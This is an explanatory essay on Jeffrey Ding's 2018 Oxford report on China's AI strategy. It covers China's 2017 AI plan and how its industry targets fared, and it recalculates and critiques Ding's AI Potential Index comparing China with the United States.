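# Early Oxford research on China's AI strategy and capabilities, and how its estimates held up

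## The Oxford group, China's 2017 plan and the fear of an AI race

*Deciphering China's AI Dream*, by Jeffrey Ding, is a study of the Chinese government's plans for artificial intelligence and of China's AI capabilities relative to those of the United States. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published it in March 2018, eight months after China's State Council (the country's cabinet) issued a national AI plan with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Ding estimated that China's capabilities were about half of America's, when some former officials and technology executives in the United States were warning of an AI race that China might win. He also started ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI.

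Comparisons of the two countries use a few technical terms. An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data, a process called training, and stores what it learns as a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. A frontier model is one of the most capable in the world at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

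### The institute and its governance group

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 so that philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists could work together on what it called "big-picture questions for human civilization". It mainly studied existential risks, meaning ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its potential. AI was at first one of several such risks. That changed after 2009, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history (Sandberg, 2024), when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

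Members of the institute then came to think that a technical solution might not be enough. Even if someone worked out how to build a safe AI system, companies and governments would still have to choose to build it and use it well. Research on those choices is called AI governance. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics who had studied peace between great powers at Yale, came to Oxford to set up a programme on it. The group, now called GovAI, traces its origins to a research group at Yale in 2016. It took the name Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018 and left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, now led by Ben Garfinkel. Sandberg attributes the departure to restrictions imposed by the administration of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The parent institute stayed at Oxford under a freeze on hiring and fundraising, and closed on 16 April 2024. Dafoe now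 directs work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

The group was small when it began studying China. Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen" people in May 2018, and GovAI's annual report for that year listed five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of £323,646 for Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI, and in 2018 it awarded the whole institute £13.3 million.

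### Why a group worried about advanced AI studied China

In the group's research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe named four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe: unshakeable totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose aims conflict with human values, and a slow loss of values under competitive pressure. Rivalry between countries bears on several of these, most directly the danger from superhuman systems. Safety measures probably take time and resources, and a laboratory or country that expects to lose if it pauses has a reason to skip them. Dafoe therefore judged the risk "likely much greater if labs and countries are racing".

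Whether such a race was under way depended partly on how close China was to the United States in AI. The agenda therefore included questions about how much advantage China gained from its ability to direct a large economy, collect and share its citizens' data, and shut out foreign competitors, and about what the United States would do to protect its lead.

An exaggerated estimate could itself be dangerous. In Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe argued that beliefs alone can start an arms race. If one government thinks that another regards AI as strategic, it has to plan for how that belief will affect the other's behaviour, whatever its own view of the technology. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which news media and national security analysts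 seized on. Putin made the remark off the cuff while commenting on students' science projects at a televised event, and Dafoe noted that Putin went on to say that Russia would share its AI with the world.

Dafoe also thought that an AI race would be harder to stop than a nuclear one. Like electricity, AI is a general-purpose technology that changes many industries, so countries have far stronger economic reasons to develop it than they had to develop nuclear energy. Nuclear inspectors can also look for activities that a country would be unlikely to undertake unless it wanted a bomb. AI development has few such signs, because developers can often adapt a system built for a harmless task to a dangerous one.

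Ding gave a similar account of his own work in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *China’s AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019). He said that China was probably second only to the United States in overall AI capability, and so mattered to anyone thinking about advanced AI. He added that even if the press had overstated Chinese strength, "important actors" would still use China as a bogeyman to justify policies they already wanted. He therefore meant to follow both what China was doing and what people elsewhere said about it.

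### Ding and his colleagues

Ding was studying for a doctorate in international relations at Oxford as a Rhodes scholar. He spoke fluent Mandarin and had worked at the US State Department and Hong Kong's Legislative Council. By August 2019 he was the group's China lead. In an interview that year, he called the 2018 report a descriptive paper, written when he was new to the area and "had a bunch of basic questions".

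Several others worked on China with him or advised him:

- Helen Toner commented on the 2018 report and supplied one of its cautions about data, that future algorithms might need less of it. In 2019 she and Ding both testified on Chinese AI before a commission of the US Congress.
- Remco Zwetsloot wrote the group's reading list on AI and international security in 2018 and joined it as a doctoral scholar in 2019, while also working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. With Toner and Ding he wrote "Beyond the AI Arms Race", a 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs* that reviewed a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee.
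- Brian Tse advised Ding on the report's treatment of AI safety in China. He became a policy affiliate of the group in 2019 and spoke that year on coordinating with China to reduce AI risk.
- Sophie-Charlotte Fischer wrote a background paper for the institute in 2017 on how the United States screens Chinese investment. In 2019 she, Dafoe and their colleague Jade Leung argued that export controls, if governments did not use them carefully, were a poor tool for a technology like AI. GovAI's annual report for 2019 summarises the piece.

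Dafoe directed the group and commented on Ding's draft, so the people who worked most closely on China were all worried about an AI race before they had measured anything. That gave them a reason to welcome a low estimate of Chinese strength, so the method behind Ding's estimate is worth checking.

### From AlphaGo to the "Sputnik moment"

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. Ding treated the match as a turning point in Chinese official thinking. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose more sharply after the match than at any other time that year. In April military thinkers, including some from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, met to discuss what it meant for command in war.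 Two professors who later advised on the State Council's plan called the match a "Sputnik moment" for China. When AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, the government barred Chinese outlets from covering it.

The phrase refers to the Soviet launch of the first artificial satellite in 1957 and the alarm that followed in America. Dafoe's agenda makes the less familiar point that American intelligence agencies already knew of Soviet progress, and that the Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that the satellite mattered little. Public opinion prevailed, and within months the government had reoriented its technology policy and set up the research agency now known as DARPA.

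American policy papers also reached Beijing. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and Baidu searches for AI jumped again. The State Council's plan of July 2017 resembled those reports so closely that the analysts Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania accused China of using America's own plan. Ding thought it reasonable to suppose that American strategy had partly inspired the Chinese plan, which would mean Washington had some power to shape what Beijing did. He also warned against "mirror-imaging", or assuming that another government reads events as one's own would. The resemblance is good evidence that the Chinese drafters had read the American reports, but weak evidence that they meant to race the United States.

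The 2017 plan, formally the New Generation AI Development Plan, aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Foreign coverage focused on this goal. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), writing for DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, pointed out that the plan also had more routine aims, such as building a system of AI regulation. They also saw official enthusiasm grow after its release. Xi Jinping mentioned AI in his report to the Communist Party's congress in October 2017, and two books on AI were on the shelf behind him in his New Year's video.

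At an event in Washington in the autumn of 2017, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, urged the US government to answer China's plan with a strategy of its own. The borrowed phrase returned to American use when the trade publication *Breaking Defense* reported their remarks under a headline declaring that America's AI "Sputnik moment" had arrived. By early 2018 concern about competition with China in AI had reached the White House, where a National Security Council memo on 5G telephone networks, a subject only loosely connected to AI, mentioned China winning the "algorithm battles".

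Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fear of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 plan, and argues that companies found the fear useful from the start. The defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. In April 2018, a month after Ding's report, Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

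The article argues against the race story, with examples chosen to support its case. Its date for the start of the fear also needs qualifying, because American officials had noticed China's progress earlier. The Obama administration had already noted in its plan for AI research that China was publishing more articles than the United States on deep learning, the dominant method in AI. China's 2017 plan gave people who had not followed publication counts a single document to cite.

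### The four beliefs that Ding called myths

Ding wrote his report during this debate, drawing on his own translations of Chinese texts, figures comparing China with other countries, and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. In the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement, he said he hoped the report would become "a foundational document" for later research and policy discussion. He organised it around four common beliefs and used different evidence to argue against each.

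1. *The 2017 plan was the start of China's AI planning.* Ding answered with earlier documents and announcements. A government plan of 2016 had already ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks, and the city of Tianjin announced a US$5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council acted.
2. *China's approach is top-down and monolithic.* Here he compared official documents to see which agencies each one put in charge, and followed what companies and local governments were doing on their own account. One plan had given four agencies the task of advancing the AI industry. The 2017 plan placed its implementation office under one of them, the science ministry, and did not mention the other three.
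3. *China is winning the AI arms race.* Against this he set numbers, combined in an index that gave China about half the American score. He added that China might define winning differently.
4. *There is little or no discussion of AI ethics and safety in China.* Ding translated passages from a 2017 book by researchers at the technology company Tencent and a government research institute, who called for "strong regulations" on AI.

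Dates show that planning began before July 2017, and there is solid support for Ding's view that the national government was joining a movement already under way in companies and cities. His argument that China's approach to AI is not monolithic depends more on interpretation. An agency's absence from a document may reflect a fight between ministries, as he and a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations suspected, or merely a division of labour. A single serious book is enough to refute the claim that nobody in China discusses AI ethics, but it cannot show whether anyone in power paid attention.

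The belief in an arms race most needed a measurement, and that measurement depended most on Ding's own choices. Press reports of an arms race between the two countries had multiplied in 2017, and Ding cited examples from *The Economist* and *The New York Times*. He came to object to the term "arms race" as well as the claim behind it. In an arms race, he told the Future of Life Institute in 2019, each side can count what the other has, as Britain and France once counted ironclad warships, but AI has no such unit. He thought the real competition was over which country could better absorb advances from abroad and spread them through its economy, which his 2018 index had not been built to measure.

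## What Chinese policy documents showed

Ding compared the 2017 plan with earlier Chinese science plans and with other governments' AI strategies to show which parts were new, and much of it was old. In February 2006 the State Council had issued a plan for science and technology up to 2020, with an estimated RMB 500 billion (about US$75 billion) for research, a call for "indigenous innovation", and 16 "megaprojects" in fields such as chip manufacturing and nuclear reactors. The government drew up a new list of megaprojects in 2016 and added AI to it in February 2017, five months before the AI plan appeared.

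Ding's foreign comparison relied partly on the 2017 Chinese book by researchers at Tencent and at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under the industry ministry. They described the United States as defending a lead, Japan as a robot superpower and Britain as aspiring to lead on ethical standards. Their heading for China was "from 'running after' to 'setting the pace'". The book is good evidence that well-placed Chinese advisers measured their country against foreign governments, but only indirect evidence about the officials who drafted the plan.

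### The targets and the meaning of "core" industry

The State Council set a general aim and a minimum size for the AI industry at three dates.

| Date | Aim for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | RMB 150 billion | RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | RMB 400 billion | RMB 5 trillion |
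| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's primary centre of AI innovation | RMB 1 trillion | RMB 10 trillion |

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) describes these amounts as the "scale" of each industry. Ding preferred "gross output", which is an industry's sales to final users plus its sales to other industries. This measure is generous because it counts a chip once when its maker sells it and again in the price of the machine that contains it.

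Chinese officials claimed world leadership in speech and image recognition, and second place in scientific papers and patents, but conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Such admissions are easier to believe than claims of success, though they also help to justify spending.

To judge how ambitious the targets were, Ding compared them with estimates from iiMedia Research, a Chinese market research firm, which put the industry at RMB 10 billion in 2016 and expected about RMB 15 billion in 2017. Measured from the 2017 figure, the 2020 target meant tenfold growth in three years. Ding warned that the State Council might have started from a different estimate.

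He also called the line between "core" and "related" industry fuzzy. Officials could therefore meet a target by changing what they counted as core. The best guide he found was an earlier plan from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry. Its core category covered work that any industry could use: research on deep learning, basic software, chips and sensors, and applied fields such as computer vision. Smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots did not count as core.

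Later official figures suggest they did move it. The core industry stood at RMB 51 billion at the end of 2019, according to a vice minister quoted in Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). iiMedia Research's report on the Chinese AI industry, *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* (2020), has the same figure, so Ding was probably right to assume the firm's estimates were close to the government's. To reach RMB 150 billion in 2020, the industry would have had to triple within a year.

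Xinhua reported in *China's AI industry scale exceeds $40b in 2020* (2021) that CAICT's figure for 2020 was US$43.4 billion, up 15 percent from 2019. This is far above the target, but CAICT was counting something different, which it called the "AI industry". Its figure implies nearly US$38 billion in 2019, about five times the vice minister's figure for that year. By the definition used in 2019, China probably missed its first target.

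In June 2022 the industry minister announced that the core AI industry had passed RMB 400 billion, the target for 2025, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). That is almost an eightfold rise in two and a half years, which is hard to believe unless the definition widened. In March 2026 a later minister put the industry at more than RMB 1.2 trillion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). By that figure, China passed its 2030 target five years early. But less than a week before, the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) had cited the national statistics bureau as expecting the core industry to reach that size only in 2026.

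CAICT also used the RMB 1.2 trillion figure, but for the whole "AI industry", including applications, which made up 55 percent of the total, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). If those applications are products for particular industries, the older definition would exclude most of them and leave about RMB 540 billion. China would still have comfortably beaten its 2025 target, but would be far from its 2030 target. The industry has clearly grown a great deal, but the official dates for passing each milestone are not very trustworthy. Officials have kept the old number for related industries, which the head of the NDRC expects to exceed RMB 10 trillion by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026).

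### Ministries, companies and public funds

Ding argued that China was not monolithic, and his first example was a dispute over the 2006 plan. Premier Wen Jiabao had asked the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the science ministry to draft it, and some 2,000 officials, researchers and business managers took part. As officials shifted the draft towards megaprojects, scientists objected to the control this gave bureaucrats over research. In autumn 2004, a group of prominent scientists from inside and outside China criticised the draft in a special issue of *Nature*.

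Ding saw signs of similar infighting over AI, beginning with the State Council's choice of the science ministry to house the 2017 plan's implementation office. The office opened that November with 15 agencies taking part. In December the industry ministry issued its own three-year AI plan, after convening 30 leading companies to work out the indicators.

The evidence for a fight in 2017 is much weaker than for the one in 2004, which was public. In the full text of the 2017 plan, the State Council told the science ministry to work "together with relevant departments" and put a leading group on science reform above them all, so it does not seem that one ministry won outright. The industry ministry's separate plan is better evidence of rivalry, but ministries everywhere write their own plans for carrying out a national one.

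Triolo and Goodrich pointed out that Chinese technology giants invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. In November 2017 the science ministry named four already successful companies to a "national team": Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Ding thought the endorsements could bring advantages, such as wider access to hospital data for Tencent, but might also weaken competition in those markets.

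Local governments and state-owned companies also set up government guidance funds, which buy stakes in businesses the state wants to encourage. For 2016, these funds had a combined fundraising target of RMB 3.3 trillion, while private funds raised RMB 2.2 trillion. Ding cited a projection that the public funds would overtake the private ones, but the two figures are not comparable because one is a target and the other is money actually raised. He reported that "more than USD 1 billion" had reached domestic start-ups.

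Published plans are also a poor guide to spending because the megaproject label alone doesn't show how much of the money was new. Ding expected the AI megaproject to bring substantial grants because earlier megaprojects had, but he also noted the cynical view that megaprojects merely repackaged programmes ministries were already running.

Ding reported that none of the 911 guidance funds had yet made a successful exit, meaning a profitable sale or stock market listing of an investment. He blamed complicated procedures for selling and limits on where and in what the funds could invest.

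A simpler explanation for part of this is the funds' age. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a history for the Carnegie Endowment, counts an average of 238 new government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018. If Ding was counting the same kind of fund, most of the 911 were no more than about four years old, and venture investors often wait longer than that for a return. Officials may also have had aims besides profit. Singer and Sheehan found government funds were more widely spread than private ones, which clustered on the coast, so the state could send AI money to inland regions that private investors ignored.

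Ding used biotechnology, which China had promoted since the 1980s, to test the older pattern of state support. Here too, the government began with a modest programme, then set up a national coordinating centre and, in 1988, issued a policy that established 30 key laboratories. Its main science programme gave the field about RMB 1.5 billion between 1986 and 2000. Three decades later Chinese scientists were doing notable work on cloning and epidemics, but China had contributed only 2.5 percent of the new molecules discovered from 2007 to 2015, compared with 56.3 percent for the United States. This suggests that sustained state support can build a large research base without making a country a leader in basic discovery.

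Ding saw two limits to the comparison. AI is useful in far more industries than biotechnology, so many more agencies and firms have a stake in it, and the private companies involved are much larger. The genomics company BGI raised US$81 million in its initial public offering, about one three-hundredth of what Alibaba had raised. Ding conceded that Alibaba's investors were buying its whole business, and pointed instead to the US$15 billion it had promised for research, though that sum covered quantum computing as well as AI. Still, no Chinese biotechnology company was nearly as powerful as Alibaba, and the government needed such companies to cooperate if it wanted results in AI.

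### Economic gain as the motive

Ding called economic benefit the "primary, immediate driving force" behind China's AI effort. PwC estimated that AI could raise China's GDP by 26 percent, the largest gain of any country, and the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that 51 percent of work activities in China could be automated. China also had strong reasons to want higher productivity, since its population was ageing and it had official growth targets to meet. The forecasts are better evidence of how much China stood to gain than of why its leaders acted.

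The 2017 plan shows both economic and security motives, and gives no good reason to place the economic ones first. After an opening paragraph on the state of the technology, its survey of China's situation discusses AI as "a new focus of international competition" and the need to protect national security before it turns to economic growth, though the order of paragraphs in a government document is not a ranking. The plan's principles also include sharing research between military and civilian users. Economic gain was still plainly a major motive, and the only amounts in the plan's list of strategic objectives are for industry output.

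Ding noted that governments do not disclose the most sensitive military uses of AI. A researcher who works from published plans will therefore find economic aims more easily than military ones, whatever the real balance.

### Who has steered Chinese AI since 2017

The 2017 plan also supports both sides of the argument over central control. Its list of principles included "market-dominant" development, under which the State Council let companies choose their technical routes. The same list praised the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". Ding accepted that the central government mattered and wrote that the plan's directives would "strongly guide" universities and private firms, but he claimed that ministries, cities and companies would respond to them in their own interest. Events after 2018 are a better test of that claim than the plan's wording.

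Singer and Sheehan divide those events into four periods:

- From 2017 to early 2020 the science ministry led, with heavy investment and little regulation.
- From 2020 to late 2022 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took over during a crackdown on technology companies.
- After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, officials eased the rules so that Chinese firms could catch up, and the NDRC gained influence.
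- A fourth period began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones.

Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and relax it when both are weak. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on very few policy shifts. Until 2025, confidence and growth also rose and fell together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Since DeepSeek's success, confidence has been high while the economy has been weak, and Singer and Sheehan do not claim to know what Beijing will do.

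Their history supports Ding's picture of competing agencies, because the lead passed from one to another twice in about six years. It also shows companies shaping the rules. In April 2023 the internet regulator published a draft that would have made developers guarantee that their training data and everything their models produced were true and accurate. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other firms lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much milder. Some strict rules also had no effect. In 2022 the regulator had ordered platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which was too vague to enforce, although other parts of that regulation pushed them to let users switch off algorithmic recommendations.

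In March 2023 the Communist Party reorganised science policy. It created a Central Science and Technology Commission above the ministries and made the science ministry its supporting office. It also moved some of the ministry's work elsewhere, including high-tech industrial planning, which went to the industry ministry. The science ministry, which seemed to have won in 2017, had lost influence within six years, as one would expect if agencies were competing. But the Party imposed this change from above, and it gave itself more direct control over science policy.

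The AI+ Initiative shows how a national campaign now works. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a slogan that made the leadership's goals clear to everyone and easier to fund. Liaoning province had already responded with a plan for an AI industry of RMB 100 billion by 2027. In August 2025 the State Council issued a full text, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The text sets numerical targets for how widely people and firms should be using AI by 2027 and 2030, but none for industry output.

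*China's next five-year bet on AI*, by Arcesati for the Berlin think tank MERICS, treats even those numbers as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. More detailed documents followed for particular sectors, including CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises. All this is close to what Ding described in 2018. The guidance funds' earlier problem also persisted, with the State Council still asking for better "investment exit mechanisms".

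Unlike in 2017, the State Council put the NDRC in charge of coordination. The NDRC allocates investment funds and approves major projects, which gives it more leverage than the science ministry had. Regions may still adapt the initiative to local conditions.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, against six in the 2021 plan, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking for demand or a sufficient power supply, and that the new plan returns control over their location to the central government. The waste is what Ding's account of self-interested local governments would predict, but the correction shows that Beijing can overrule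 them, at least on paper. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, noted that the plan also loosens some control, giving leading companies "greater autonomy" over technical routes and partners in state-funded projects. He found the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics", so neither change is certain to happen as written.

Beijing's treatment of companies gives good grounds for arguing that Ding underestimated its power. During the crackdown, the authorities halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba US$2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. After R1 appeared, according to reports that Singer and Sheehan cite, officials in Zhejiang province screened DeepSeek's potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees handed in their passports. Arcesati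 describes government incentives for data centres to replace American chips with Chinese ones, and a reported plan for up to RMB 500 billion in further subsidies for chip companies. Rivalry between ministries doesn't weaken this argument, because officials can fight over who carries out a policy even when none of them can refuse it.

DeepSeek's origins complicate that case. The company grew out of a hedge fund and was not on the science ministry's national team of 2017, and the controls on its staff came after it had succeeded. China's leaders have also pushed AI companies to use domestic hardware without putting the same pressure on how they train their models, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Several leading Chinese laboratories face accusations of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers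 of a stronger one, and the commission expected DeepSeek to keep using such methods.

Beijing steers chips, construction and the movements of key people much more firmly than it steers research. Ding was right that companies had freedom in their technical work. He had little evidence in early 2018 of how far the state would go against a private firm, because he could point only to Party committees in some 35 technology companies and a proposal that regulators take one-percent stakes in the largest.

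## The AI Potential Index and how it was calculated

Ding built the AI Potential Index (AIPI) to estimate China's AI capabilities, because policy documents showed only what Chinese officials wanted from AI. The index scores each country from 0 to 100 for its share of the world's AI capabilities. A country would score 100 if it completely controlled the technology. China scored 17 and the United States 33, and these two scores are the entire basis for Ding's estimate that China had "about half" the AI capabilities of the United States.

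### The eight measures

Ding divided the inputs to AI progress into four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, he chose one or more proxy measures, countable figures that stand in for something that can't be measured directly, and expressed each as a percentage of the world total.

| Driver | Proxy measure | Year | China | United States |
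|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production | 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| Hardware | Funding of FPGA makers | 2017 | 7.6% (US$34.4 million) | 42.4% (US$192.5 million) |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 2016 | 20.0% (1.4 billion) | 5.5% (416.7 million) |
| Research | AI experts | Not given (2017 source) | 13.1% (39,200) | 26.2% (78,700) |
| Research | AAAI conference presentations | 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
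| Commercial | AI companies | 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| Commercial | Investment in AI companies | 2012–2016 | 6.6% (US$2.6 billion) | 43.4% (US$17.2 billion) |
| Commercial | Equity funding of AI start-ups | 2017 | 48% | 38% |

FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) holds one of the leading AI research conferences.

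Ding first averaged the measures within each driver. China's hardware score, for example, is the average of 4 and 7.6, which is 5.8. He then averaged the four drivers:

- China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17.1
- United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 32.5

He rounded these to 17 and 33. Before rounding, China's score was 53 percent of the American one. China led only in data and was furthest behind in hardware, where its score was an eighth of the American one.

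Because Ding averaged in two stages, some measures count for more than others. Phone users are the only measure of data, so they make up a quarter of the index. Each hardware and research measure makes up an eighth, and each commercial measure a twelfth. These differences reflect how many measures had reliable numbers for both countries. They matter little, since China would score 48 percent of the American total if all eight measures counted equally.

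Ding deliberately gave the four drivers equal weight. AI experts surveyed in 2016 had disagreed about how sensitive progress was to each kind of input. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) notes that most indexes of this kind use equal weights, but warns that this can "disguise the absence of a statistical or an empirical basis". It treats all weights as value judgements and accepts an index if its builder is open about the choices. Ding was open about his choices, publishing every figure, calling the index a "first-cut" and suggesting that readers change the weights to test their own views.

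Ding also did not adjust for population. The OECD recommends doing so when an index compares large and small countries, because otherwise the large ones score well simply for being large. But Ding wanted to measure each country's share of the world's AI strength, and size is a real advantage in that.

### Could data outweigh everything else?

Ding used the index to test an argument by Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu. In a 2017 podcast interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Lu said that even a million great engineers could not build a system that understands conversation without data for it to learn from. He compared data to land in farming societies and equipment in industrial ones, and expected it to become "a primary means of production". He thought China had a structural advantage because its policies made some kinds of data easier to acquire. Kai-Fu Lee made the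 same argument when he said that if data was the new oil, China was "the new Saudi Arabia", a line quoted in CSET's *Messier than Oil*.

The test asks how much more data would have to count than each of the other drivers for the two countries to draw level. Call that number w. China's other three drivers add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6, so the scores are equal when

20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6

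which simplifies to 14.5w = 76.1, or w = 5.25. Data would have to count more than five times as much as chips, more than five times as much as research, and more than five times as much as the commercial sector.

Ding wrote that the relative importance of data had to increase "over four times", which is true but understates the increase. He multiplied the data driver by a factor x, divided the other three by the same x, and found that x was about 2.29. Since x was more than 2, he reasoned that the increase had to be more than 2 times 2. The exact figure is x squared, which is 5.25.

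At that weight, data would make up 64 percent of the index and the other drivers 12 percent each. Both countries would score 18.6. China's score would rise by only a point and a half, while the American score would fall by almost 14, so the two would tie mainly because American chips, researchers and companies would count for much less. If the four drivers kept equal weights and the American share of data stayed at 5.5 percent, China would need about 82 percent of the world's data to catch up.

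Ding was testing a stronger claim than the one Lu made in the interview, so the test makes Lu's argument look more extreme than it was. Lu told Y Combinator that data was easier to get in China "for certain segments, not on everything", and he talked mostly about commercial uses. He expected China to deploy self-driving cars more widely than other countries within three to five years, but thought Chinese laboratories were unlikely to match the research of DeepMind or OpenAI in the next few years. These views are consistent with the United States being well ahead overall. Lu also had a business reason to praise Baidu's home market.

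The result also depends on the phone figures, and Ding said that the test assumed his proxies were fairly accurate. He looked for each country's share of the world's data but found forecasts only for China, so he used phones as the proxy for both countries. One forecast, by the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was that China would have 20 percent of the world's data by 2020, which happens to match its share of phones.

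The American figure is more doubtful. It must count subscriptions rather than people, because 416.7 million is more than the population of the United States. The two percentages also imply different world totals, 7.0 billion for China's share and 7.6 billion for the American share. Using the larger total for both would lower China's share to 18.5 percent and raise the weight needed for parity to 5.9.

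A more serious problem is that the phone figures count people where they live, whereas American companies collect data from users all over the world. *Much Ado About Data* (2019), from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, gave WeChat, China's main messaging app, 1.1 billion users and Facebook 2.3 billion. If those figures reflected the two countries' access to data, the United States would lead on all four drivers, and giving data more weight could not bring China level. One app per country is no better a proxy than phones, but the comparison shows that China's lead in data depends on leaving out American companies' foreign users. In a note to his table, Ding listed the data held by multinational companies among possible improvements to the measure, and added that American firms had had difficulty moving European data to the United States.

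Other evidence suggests that phones understate China's advantage. The same note cites a report in which Lee's investment firm and the consultancy Eurasia Group said that Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans. MacroPolo called this "depth", meaning how many aspects of a person's life a company can observe, and judged that China was ahead. China also had better access to data from public places, through its street cameras and city governments. Phone counts also leave out the United States' advantages, which were more accurate and better-stored data from a more diverse range of people. American hospitals, for example, had digitised far more of their records, and a medical system can't be trained on handwritten slips.

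The number of phone users was a weak guide to data in 2018 and would be a worse one today, because the kinds of data that developers want have changed. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), developers of frontier models have largely used up the open web, so public text no longer gives anyone much of an advantage. The scarce data are now the industrial and operational records that companies keep private.

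### Chips

The semiconductor shares come from the International Trade Administration's *2016 Top Markets Report Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The agency assigned each sale to the country where the seller had its headquarters. It included companies that design chips but own no factories, and left out foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The figures are therefore shares of sales by companies based in each country, although Ding's table labels them as shares of production.

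The gap between the United States and China is much smaller when measured by number of factories. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing* lists 94 advanced chip plants worldwide at the end of 2015, including 17 (18 percent) in the United States and 9 (10 percent) in China. But the headquarters figures were probably better for Ding's purpose, because a factory in China may belong to a foreign company and much of America's strength in AI chips lies in design.

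Countries can also use imported chips. According to Ding, domestic production met less than 13 percent of China's demand for integrated circuits, and imports supplied most of the rest. Chinese developers therefore had far more computing power in 2018 than a hardware score of 5.8 suggests. The score is a better guide to how vulnerable they were to losing foreign suppliers. The United States had already barred Intel from selling some of its powerful processors to China in 2015.

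The FPGA measure is the weakest of the eight. FPGAs mostly run systems that developers have already trained, and Ding himself wrote that graphics processing units (GPUs) were the best chips for training AI. He also quoted a Microsoft researcher who called GPUs "the real weapon". Four of the ten leading American chipmakers specialised in GPUs, and none of the ten leading Chinese ones did. The index has no separate measure for GPUs, but FPGA funding makes up an eighth of it.

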